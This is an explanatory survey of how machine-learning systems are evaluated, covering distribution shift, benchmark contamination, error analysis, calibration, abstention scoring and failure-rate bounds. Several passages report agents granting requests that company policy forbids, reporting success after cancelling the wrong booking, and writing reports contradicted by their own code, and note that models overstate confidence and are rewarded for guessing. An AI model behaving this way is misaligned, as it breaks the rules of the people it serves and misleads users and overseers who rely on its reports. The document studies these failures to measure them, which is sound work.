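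Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the program's performance varied across nine hospitals in one network and was worse where sepsis was more common. In October 2022, the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the program. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the program's reliance on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training reduces the shift between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital its own version, so validation at one hospital no longer applies to the version used at another.

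### Fresh questions for language models

A language model's training data may include a published test and its answers, a problem called benchmark contamination. Researchers check for it by writing new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write roughly 1,200 school mathematics problems as difficult as those in GSM8K, a widely used public test. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation, though the correlation was moderate.

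Annual competitions supply new questions without any extra work. In 2025, Balunović and colleagues launched MathArena, which tests models on competitions as soon as the problems appear. Since one year's problems may be harder than another's, they compared the models with each year's human contestants. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024, a US school competition, than their AIME 2025 results would suggest. Balunović and colleagues took this as strong evidence of contamination, but the best models also did well on hard competitions they could not have seen.

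A newly published test may still contain questions that closely resemble the model's training data. Shortly after the 2025 AIME, the computer scientist Papailiopoulos searched the web and found near-copies of some of its problems on older pages.

Contamination can also affect tests of practical work such as SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real bugs reported in public software projects. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the text of a bug report and asked which file contained the bug. The best result was 76% for projects in the benchmark and 53% for other projects. Without access to the code, a model must rely on clues in the report or on what it remembers. The models could have done better on the benchmark projects because they had seen these particular bugs or because they were generally familiar with famous projects. Only the first would make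 the benchmark scores misleading for other work on the same projects.

A drop in score on fresh questions is therefore ambiguous, like the drop on the new ImageNet photographs. The model may have memorised the old questions, or the new ones may be harder. Matching the two sets by how often people solve the questions helps if enough people try each one. With too few people, chance can distort the match, as it did in the ImageNet replication.

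### "Out-of-distribution" when the training data is the web

To call a test out-of-distribution, evaluators need to know what data the model was trained on. ImageNet networks were trained on photographs, so sketches and paintings were new to them. CLIP, a model from OpenAI that links images with text, was trained on hundreds of millions of pairs from the web and did far better on sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) suspected that this was because its training data included many sketches. They sorted a large public collection of web images into photographs and artistic renditions and trained CLIP models on only one kind. Performance on the other kind fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained networks. They conclude that even very large datasets had not solved the problem of generalising to a new domain.

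This experiment was possible because the collection was public. Developers of leading language models rarely disclose their training data, so an outsider can't establish that a given text or image was absent from it. Smaller models have the same problem when their starting values, called pretrained weights, come from a network someone else trained, because that network's training data may have included the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of domain generalisation requires an unseen test domain but ignores pretrained weights.

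Developers can also leak information about the test domain when they choose the settings that every training method needs. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out that anyone who chooses settings by their score on the new domain has already used that domain. When they set fixed rules for choosing settings and implemented the methods carefully, standard training did as well as methods designed for new domains on all seven of their datasets.

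One response is to define the test without reference to the training data. A software library in the OECD catalogue defines a classifier as generalising if it handles changes of viewpoint, setting or clutter that would not trouble an ordinary person. Such a test can show whether a system correctly classifies a cow in a desert, but not whether it does so because its training data included thousands of them. That distinction may not matter to a buyer whose data resemble the test, but it does when the buyer's data are unlike anything on the web, such as a company's internal documents or data on a new disease.

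### How far one new test set generalises

A new hospital is only one of many where a program might run. Suppose testers try the tuberculosis program on 2,000 images from each of five hospitals, and it scores 92%, 90%, 88%, 85% and 70%. Pooling the 10,000 images gives 85% with a margin of error of 0.7 points, but that margin applies only to these five hospitals. Predicting the score at a sixth requires accounting for the variation between hospitals, and the usual 95% prediction interval for such a small sample runs from 58% to beyond 100%. More images from the same five hospitals would barely narrow it. Testers need to include more hospitals, though those that volunteer for a study may not be typical.

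A new site also changes several things at once. If the program does badly there, the cause could be the scanner, the patients' ages or the way radiologists write their reports, and each would need a different remedy. Navarro and colleagues avoid part of this problem by re-splitting one driving dataset. To test how a model handles unfamiliar danger, for example, they score every scene for how much it matters to the car's safety, hold out the top 15%, and train on the rest. The cameras and file formats stay the same, but riskier scenes may also be busier, so the split may still change more than one thing. The method can also produce only shifts that the original dataset already contains.

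New labels alone can lower measured accuracy. If a yes-or-no classifier is right 90% of the time and 5% of the new labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is 86%. Taori and colleagues therefore included only natural shifts whose test sets people had thoroughly reviewed. Medical testers often can't do the same, because two hospitals may disagree about what counts as the disease. One panel of doctors can relabel both sets, but this replaces each hospital's definition with the panel's.

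## Error analysis: sorting failures by type, group and consequence

A test at a new hospital may show that a program makes more errors there. Error analysis sorts those errors to find out which patients they affect and what happens to those patients, which an error count doesn't show. For a yes-or-no classifier, the analysis starts with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the program's answers with the correct ones.

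### The confusion matrix

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease. A program's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, is 95%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is also 95%. These are the results for 10,000 patients:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Healthy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Recall, another name for sensitivity, is 95/100 here. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, is only 95/590, or 16%, because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1. False alarms from 5% of the healthy patients are therefore over five times as numerous as true alarms from 95% of the sick ones.

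The matrix also shows that improving specificity would raise precision more than improving sensitivity would. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to 17%, whereas a specificity of 99% would raise it to 49%. Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that cleared everybody would score 99%, higher than this program's 95%.

### Unequal costs

A rival program has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. On the same patients it misses 20 cases and raises 99 false alarms, so it makes 119 errors and the original program makes 500. Whether it is the better program depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If one missed case costs as much as *c* false alarms, the total costs are

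original program: 495 + 5*c*,

rival program: 99 + 20*c*.

The totals are equal at *c* = 26.4. For a slow, treatable disease with *c* = 10, the rival is better (299 against 545). For a dangerous infection with *c* = 100, the original is better (995 against 2,099). The break-even point also depends on how common the disease is. If 10% of patients had it, the original program would be better whenever a missed case counted for more than 2.4 false alarms. Two hospitals that weigh the two errors the same way may therefore need different programs if the disease is more common among one hospital's patients.

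The same cost ratio, *c*, determines when a program should flag a patient. Flagging is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *c*), which is 9% for *c* = 10 and 1% for *c* = 100. This rule works only if the program's probabilities are accurate.

### Error rates by group

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

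Testers need a separate confusion matrix for each group, because groups can match on one rate and differ on another. Suppose the disease program has 95% sensitivity and specificity for both younger and older patients, but 1% of the younger patients and 10% of the older ones are sick. Then 16% of the alarms for younger patients are true, compared with 68% for older patients. If a disease is more common in one group, no useful program that raises false alarms can have equal sensitivity, specificity and precision in both, so someone has to decide which rate matters most.

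### Automatic search for weak slices

A tester can have a program search for slices, which are subsets of the data such as women over 60 whose image came from a portable scanner, instead of naming the groups in advance as worst-group accuracy requires. The number of possible slices grows quickly as attributes are combined. With ten recorded attributes of four values each, 40 slices are defined by one attribute, 720 by two and 7,680 by three. If nobody recorded the attributes, the program can group similar inputs, and a person then looks for what the inputs in each group have in common.

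A tester who checks many slices will find some where the classifier looks weak by chance. Suppose its true error rate is 10% in every slice, and the tester checks 1,000 separate slices of 100 patients each. The worst slice will typically contain about 21 errors, and a significance test at the usual 5% level could wrongly flag as many as 50 slices.

The tester can divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of slices (the Bonferroni correction). A slice then needs at least 24 errors to count as weak, and one with a true error rate of 20% would reach that only 19% of the time. It is better to search for weak slices in one set of patients, then check only the five worst on new patients. With 100 new patients per slice, 19 errors are enough to confirm that a slice is weak. A slice with a true error rate of 20% therefore has a 64% chance of being confirmed if it is among the five.

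In *Taxi* (2026), four AI agents each judged whether 2,737 warnings from a security scanner pointed to real software flaws. All four were wrong about 574 warnings, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. These shared errors were concentrated in one software project, which accounted for 265 of them. All four agents were wrong about 33% of that project's warnings and 16% of the others. The project's 803 warnings come from 42 versions of its code, so many may be near-copies, which makes the evidence weaker than the number of warnings suggests. Without this project, there were still 309 shared errors, compared with about 65 expected by chance, so the project explains only part of the overlap.

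### Coding failures by hand

A confusion matrix has too few categories for an agent, which can fail by misreading a request, using the wrong tool or stopping too early. Researchers sort such failures by qualitative coding, a method from the social sciences:

1. Read a sample of failed runs and note what went wrong in each.
2. Group the notes into draft categories and write a definition of each.
3. Have two people sort the same runs independently.
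4. Measure how much they agree beyond chance.
5. Discuss the disagreements, revise the definitions and repeat from step 3 with new runs. When agreement is high enough, sort the rest.

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a taxonomy from 150 records of systems in which several language models work together. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, such as an agent not knowing when to stop; breakdowns between agents, such as one ignoring another's input; and inadequate checking of the result. The annotators' agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which is defined as

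κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

For example, two audits checked the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found faults in 24 tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 25, and its team learned of the earlier audit only afterwards. Both audits flagged 20 tasks and neither flagged 21, so they agreed on 82%. If each audit had flagged as many tasks as it did but chosen them at random, the expected agreement would have been 50% (0.50 × 0.48 + 0.50 × 0.52). Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

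The correction for chance can be large. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, report that two models labelling the same runs agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.82. Two coders who each assigned a random 95% of failures to the same category would also agree about 91% of the time, but their kappa would be zero.

Coders often disagree when they first sort failures by type. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, was initially only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases. For example, if an agent cancels the wrong booking because it never asked which one the customer meant, one coder may call this a wrong action and another a failure to ask. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts needed five rounds to reach 0.85 on a sample of 50 runs by research agents.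 They agreed more easily on failures that left evidence, such as code that contradicted the agent's report, than on failures of judgement.

A kappa reached after several rounds of discussion shows that a team has learned to apply its own definitions, but other people may apply them differently. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a harder test, in which two separate panels of three people sorted the same 182 failed runs. The overall kappa was 0.66, and only 12 of the 18 failure types had a kappa of at least 0.5. High agreement also doesn't show that the categories are useful or the explanations correct, since two coders can share a mistaken view of why an agent failed.

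### Automated coders

Reading every run takes a long time. The dataset in *Failure as a Process* (2026) contains 1,794 runs by coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total. Language models helped with the labelling, but two people independently annotated each of the 1,184 failures and decided the final labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. It may have been raised by the models' suggestions if both annotators saw the same ones.

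Models working without people are less consistent. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted failures in six environments, and their kappa on the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. The automated judge in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reached a kappa of only 0.51 against human labels after 14 rounds of tuning. Its results also depended heavily on the instructions. For failures caused by running out of time, a short definition gave a kappa of 0.48, while a more elaborate one gave zero because the judge never chose that category.

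One remedy is to use several models and send disputed cases to people. In *ReCast* (2026), three models each identified the step where each of 1,496 failed runs went wrong. All three agreed on 766 runs, and two agreed on another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384. This saves work, but it can't catch mistakes that the models share. The four agents in *Taxi* often made the same mistakes.

### Severity weights

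A severity weight expresses how much harm one type of error does relative to another. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 customer requests.

| Error | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing reply | 1 | 10 | 60 |
| Refund of the wrong amount | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Customer's data sent to a stranger | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Total errors | | 25 | 65 |
| Weighted harm | | 610 | 110 |

Agent A makes fewer errors but does more than five times as much harm, though this result depends on the severity weights. In their reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues weighted low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so a high-severity violation counted only four times as much as a low-severity one. With those weights, Agent A would look safer, scoring 12.5 to Agent B's 17.5.

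Testers can measure the cost of a wrong refund, but they cannot measure how many confusing replies are as bad as one leak of personal data. Hazard analysis can show how an error could lead to an accident, but someone still has to judge how bad the accident would be. Testers should therefore publish the count for each type of error so that readers can apply their own weights.

Agents with similar success rates can differ in how much harm they are likely to do. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 airline tasks in which a simulated customer pressed for something that company policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally likely to solve a task on all five runs, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant the forbidden request. The ratio is imprecise with so few tasks, but the difference would matter to an airline choosing between the two.

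Testers can also sort errors by whether the action changed anything. Cuadron and colleagues separated actions that alter the database, such as cancelling a booking, from those that only look something up, and compared runs with a successful reference run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing database change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. This difference is partly because τ-bench scores runs by checking the final state of the database. The distinction is still useful for deciding when a person should approve an agent's action, since database changes made up only 14% to 18% of steps.

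### Errors in the answer key

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test labels. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets, using a program to flag suspicious labels and people to check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. By that estimate, a classifier that was always right would score at most 94% on the ImageNet set.

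Faults were much more common in τ-bench. In one task, the answer key gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although company policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, so an agent that follows the policy fails. In other tasks, the key accepts only one of several valid outcomes. Cuadron and colleagues also judged 31 of the 50 customer instructions too vague. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card".

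They then corrected the answer keys and clarified the instructions. GPT-5's success rate rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1% and Qwen3's from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 moved from last of the three to first. With only 50 tasks, its lead over Claude could be due to chance, but its 34-point rise is too large to be explained that way.

The Princeton team left out the 24 faulty tasks instead of correcting them. The table gives the average scores of 13 agents on all 50 tasks and on the other 26, calculated from Princeton's *Benchmark* page and its page for the 26 tasks, respectively.

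| Average of 13 agents | All 50 tasks | 26 checked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration (1 is perfect) | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 81% | 86% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Removing faulty tasks improves calibration, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when a wrong answer key is used to grade it. Consistency may not improve, and the average can even fall, because an agent that fails an impossible task on every run gets a perfect consistency score for that task.

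Kirgis and colleagues sorted the 25 tasks flagged in their audit into nine that contradicted the company's policy, eight with ambiguous instructions and eight with database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that increase may come from the method, because the team began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed and told its automated judges to consider only failed runs. This approach finds answer keys that reject correct work but misses those that accept bad work.

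The automated judges also flagged too many tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, 12 of which the team considered sound. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have removed these 12 too, along with some failures caused by the agents rather than the tasks.

Answer keys that accept wrong answers can also inflate scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench. Under these tests, Atlassian's Rovo Dev, a leading agent, fell from 76.8% to 61.2% and from third place to eighth.

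### Failures that nobody finds

Comparing two independent audits gives an estimate of how many faulty tasks both missed. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 20 of the 24 tasks in the Amazon team's audit, or 83%. If they found the same share of all faulty tasks, their total of 25 implies that there are 30. The two audits together flagged 29, which leaves about one undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is too high if some of the flagged tasks are sound, and too low if the faulty tasks that one team missed were also harder for the other to find.

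This calculation requires two teams to search the same cases, which rarely happens once a system is in use. If an agent cancels the wrong booking and reports success, the company will record a success unless the customer complains. A tally of known failures will therefore include a smaller share of silent failures than of those people notice easily, such as crashes.

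## Confidence scores as a warning of error

An error does less harm if the system marks the output as possibly wrong. Suppose one version of the tuberculosis program mislabels 50 of 1,000 radiographs and marks none as uncertain. Another version mislabels 80 but marks 100 radiographs as uncertain, including 65 of the 80 it mislabels. If a radiologist then reads those 100 correctly, only 15 errors remain, so the less accurate version is safer, though it requires 100 extra readings. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, argue that failing gracefully depends on accurate confidence scores and on detecting inputs the system wasn't built for.

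### Calibration and discrimination

Most classifiers give a probability with each label, which testers treat as the system's confidence. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the observed share of correct answers, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over all bins of (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|,

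where *n*_b is the number of answers in the bin and *n* the total.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

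The table compares three systems that each answer 70 of the same 100 questions correctly.

| System | Reported confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Informative | 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident | 99% on the same 60, 80% on the same 40 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

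The constant system is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning of error, because its 30 errors have the same confidence as its right answers. The overconfident system has a much worse ECE but is more useful. Someone who checks its 40 less confident answers will find 24 of its 30 errors. Its developers can also correct its confidence scores by replacing 99% with 90% and 80% with 40%, whereas no such correction would help the constant system. The two systems have similar Brier scores, so the Brier score can't replace the other two measures.

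Discrimination is enough for deciding which answers to check first, but a rule such as "flag a patient if the probability of disease is above 9%" also needs calibration. One can improve without the other, as the Princeton study found for agents on GAIA.

### How bins change the calibration error

Too few bins hide calibration errors. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence on half of its answers and 50% on the rest, but is right 70% of the time on both halves. With a single bin, the average confidence equals the accuracy, so the ECE is zero, but with a separate bin for each half it is 20 points.

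Using too many bins makes a system look worse calibrated than it is. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 1,000 answers with confidences between 65% and 75%. With ten bins of 100 answers, chance alone produces an average gap of almost 4 points between confidence and accuracy. With 100 bins of ten answers, the average gap is about 11 points.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier, whose true calibration error is zero. With 200 images and the usual 15 bins of equal width, the measured ECE was consistently well above zero. Bins that each hold the same number of answers gave more accurate estimates. In a comparison of three correction methods on ten networks, the standard ECE ranked the best method first for only three networks, while an alternative that adjusts the number of bins to the data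 did so for seven.

The best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of test items, according to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), so eight times as much data justifies only twice as many bins. Newer methods, such as the one in *V-ECE* (2026), do not use bins. Until one of these methods becomes standard, two published ECEs are comparable only if the testers used the same kind and number of bins and similar amounts of data.

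### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. Suppose a system answers ten questions with confidences of 99%, 97%, 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%, and the answers at 85%, 60% and 50% are wrong.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
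| 55% | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| 70% | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| 85% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 90% | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Plotting the error rate against the share answered gives a risk-coverage curve. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate, but raising it from 70% to 85% here removes two right answers and keeps the wrong one. The constant system above has only one point on its curve, because any threshold makes it answer either everything or nothing.

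A hospital whose radiologists have time to read 30% of the images should compare programs by their error rates on the 70% that each program is most confident about. The program with the fewest errors overall may not have the fewest on that 70%. Testers also need to choose the confidence threshold on one set of data and measure the error rate on another, because the threshold with the lowest error rate on any one set got there partly by luck.

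### Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

A classifier trained on ten classes will assign one of them to any picture, even a picture of something else. An out-of-distribution detector scores how familiar each input is, and the system rejects inputs with low scores. The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest class probability as its score.

*OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar inputs, uses AUROC, which here is the probability that a familiar input scores higher than an unfamiliar one. It also reports the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), which is the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

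Near shifts involve new classes that resemble the familiar ones, and far shifts involve very different pictures. For the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, the photographs of CIFAR-100 are near and the handwritten digits of MNIST are far. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports these OpenOOD results for a new detector designed for CLIP and similar models:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | FPR95 |
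|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO photographs (near) | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST (far) | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST (far) | 100% | 0% |

Although its AUROC is 84%, this detector accepts 61% of the NINCO photographs at the usual threshold. If 1% of 10,000 inputs were of this kind, it would catch 39 of the 100 and wrongly reject 495 familiar images, so only 7% of its rejections would be correct. "Unfamiliar" here means only that an image's class isn't on the list. CLIP's training data from the web may well include digits and textures.

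Far shifts can be harder to detect than near ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) lists OpenOOD results for older detectors. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the highest-probability detector had an AUROC of 80.4% on near shifts and 77.6% on far ones. A detector that does well on one dataset can also do poorly on another. The MDS detector scored 86.7% on near shifts from CIFAR-10 but 58.8% on near shifts from CIFAR-100, not much better than chance.

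A detector can also reject too many images. If it rejects every foggy photograph of a car, it discards images the classifier might have labelled correctly. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) therefore added a "full-spectrum" test, in which the detector has to accept familiar classes in altered conditions and still reject new classes.

### Sources of confidence in language models

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This requires no extra runs, but not every supplier discloses the token probabilities. The answer's probability also mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. If a model gives 45% to "Queens, New York" and 45% to "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace, each answer looks doubtful even though both are correct.

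Testers can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works with any model. However, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. It also explains that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so training rewards a confident tone even when the model is likely to be wrong.

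Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Such disagreement is a sign that the model lacks the knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) compared the meanings of answers instead of their exact words, so that different wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement. The method requires several runs per question and misses errors that the model repeats. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so at least five trials gave the same wrong number.

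A follow-up study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), had each model answer 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of all questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The error rate among answered questions therefore fell from 47% to 25%, so inconsistency is a useful warning of error, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

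### Why scoring rewards guessing

This change made GPT-5 worse by the usual measure, accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives a similar example from SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model has higher accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

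Kalai and colleagues argue that such scoring is one reason language models keep stating falsehoods. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so guessing is never worse on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for abstaining.

They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and stating this rule in the question. The average score for answering is then

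*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average, whereas under ordinary scoring it gains 0.6.

The follow-up study tested this proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Abstaining when two answers disagreed lowered all four models' accuracy under ordinary scoring, but raised their scores when the questions stated the penalty for errors. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without this method, so they would have done better by never answering. These results confirm that the incentive exists, but they don't show how much of the problem it causes, because the study didn't train any models under different scoring rules. The study also acknowledges that real users rarely state how sure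 they want a model to be.

Some newer benchmarks already deduct points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) scores models on 6,000 difficult factual questions by subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, uses the same formula on a harder selection of questions. The table's figures for wrong and other answers are calculated from the published scores.

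| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 36% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. The choice between them depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user. According to Jackson and colleagues, the test behind these figures tells models to answer only if they are confident, so the models may guess more often without that instruction.

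The "hallucination rate" published with these scores is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, so GPT-5's 81% doesn't mean that 81% of its answers were wrong. A model can also get a low rate by abstaining too often. A model that never answered would have a rate of zero, and its net score of 0 would have put it fourth of 36 models in 2025. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini declined to answer half of the questions.

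### Shift, attacks and old thresholds

Calibration can fail when the data change. If the tuberculosis program reports 95% confidence with each positive result, it is calibrated on the Shenzhen test images but badly overconfident at the US clinic, where the disease is rarer and only 15% of positive results are right.

Attackers can target confidence directly. If projected gradient descent continues after the label has changed, it can make the network highly confident in the wrong label. An attacker could also lower the confidence of correct answers until the system sends every case to a person. Testers therefore need to measure calibration and detection under attack as well as accuracy.

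A threshold can become outdated without an attack. If a new scanner produces sharper images and the program's confidence rises while its accuracy stays the same, fewer errors will fall below the old threshold. ISO/IEC's draft requires operators to collect representative data regularly and check the system against the thresholds from validation, more often where the risk is higher. The sample has to include high-confidence answers, because a hospital that reviews only the images marked as uncertain will miss the errors the program made with high confidence.

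## Records from deployed systems: failure rates and accident investigations

A deployed system's records show how it performs on the inputs it receives in use, which no test set fully reproduces. The worst failures may be so rare that even a long record contains one or none. A long record without failures still puts an upper limit on how common they are, and a detailed investigation of a single failure can reveal its cause.

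### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of no failures in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence level takes 3 million tests without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

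Repeats of the same test don't count as new ones. Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. If the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, the tester has run only 100 different tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.3%.

Testing alone can't establish the lowest failure rates engineers aim for. The strictest aviation level Lohn lists is about one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a single machine would have to run without failure for more than 340,000 years to demonstrate that rate. Lohn notes that a system can be more reliable than its parts. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one pedestrian in a million. Fog that affects both sensors would make these joint misses much more common.

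### Miles needed to compare deaths

In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. If no deaths occurred, the rule of three gives 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

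A real fleet will eventually be involved in a death, so the more useful calculation allows for some. If the human rate is λ₀ and the fleet's true rate is λ, the distance needed to show that the fleet is safer is

*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to show the improvement, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so showing a 20% reduction in reported injuries takes only 161 million miles. The human death rate can also change during the test; in 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

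A writer in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected in December 2025 that this approach ignores the evidence developers gather before driving on public roads. Suppose a car either has a fault that kills someone every 50 million miles on average or has practically no risk of killing anyone. After 100 million miles without a death, an engineer who initially gave the fault a 50% chance should lower that to 12%, while one whose earlier tests justified a 10% chance should lower it to 1.5%. The same mileage therefore supports a stronger safety claim when combined with earlier evidence. However, someone has to justify the starting figure, and the writer accepts that strong safety claims remain hard to prove.

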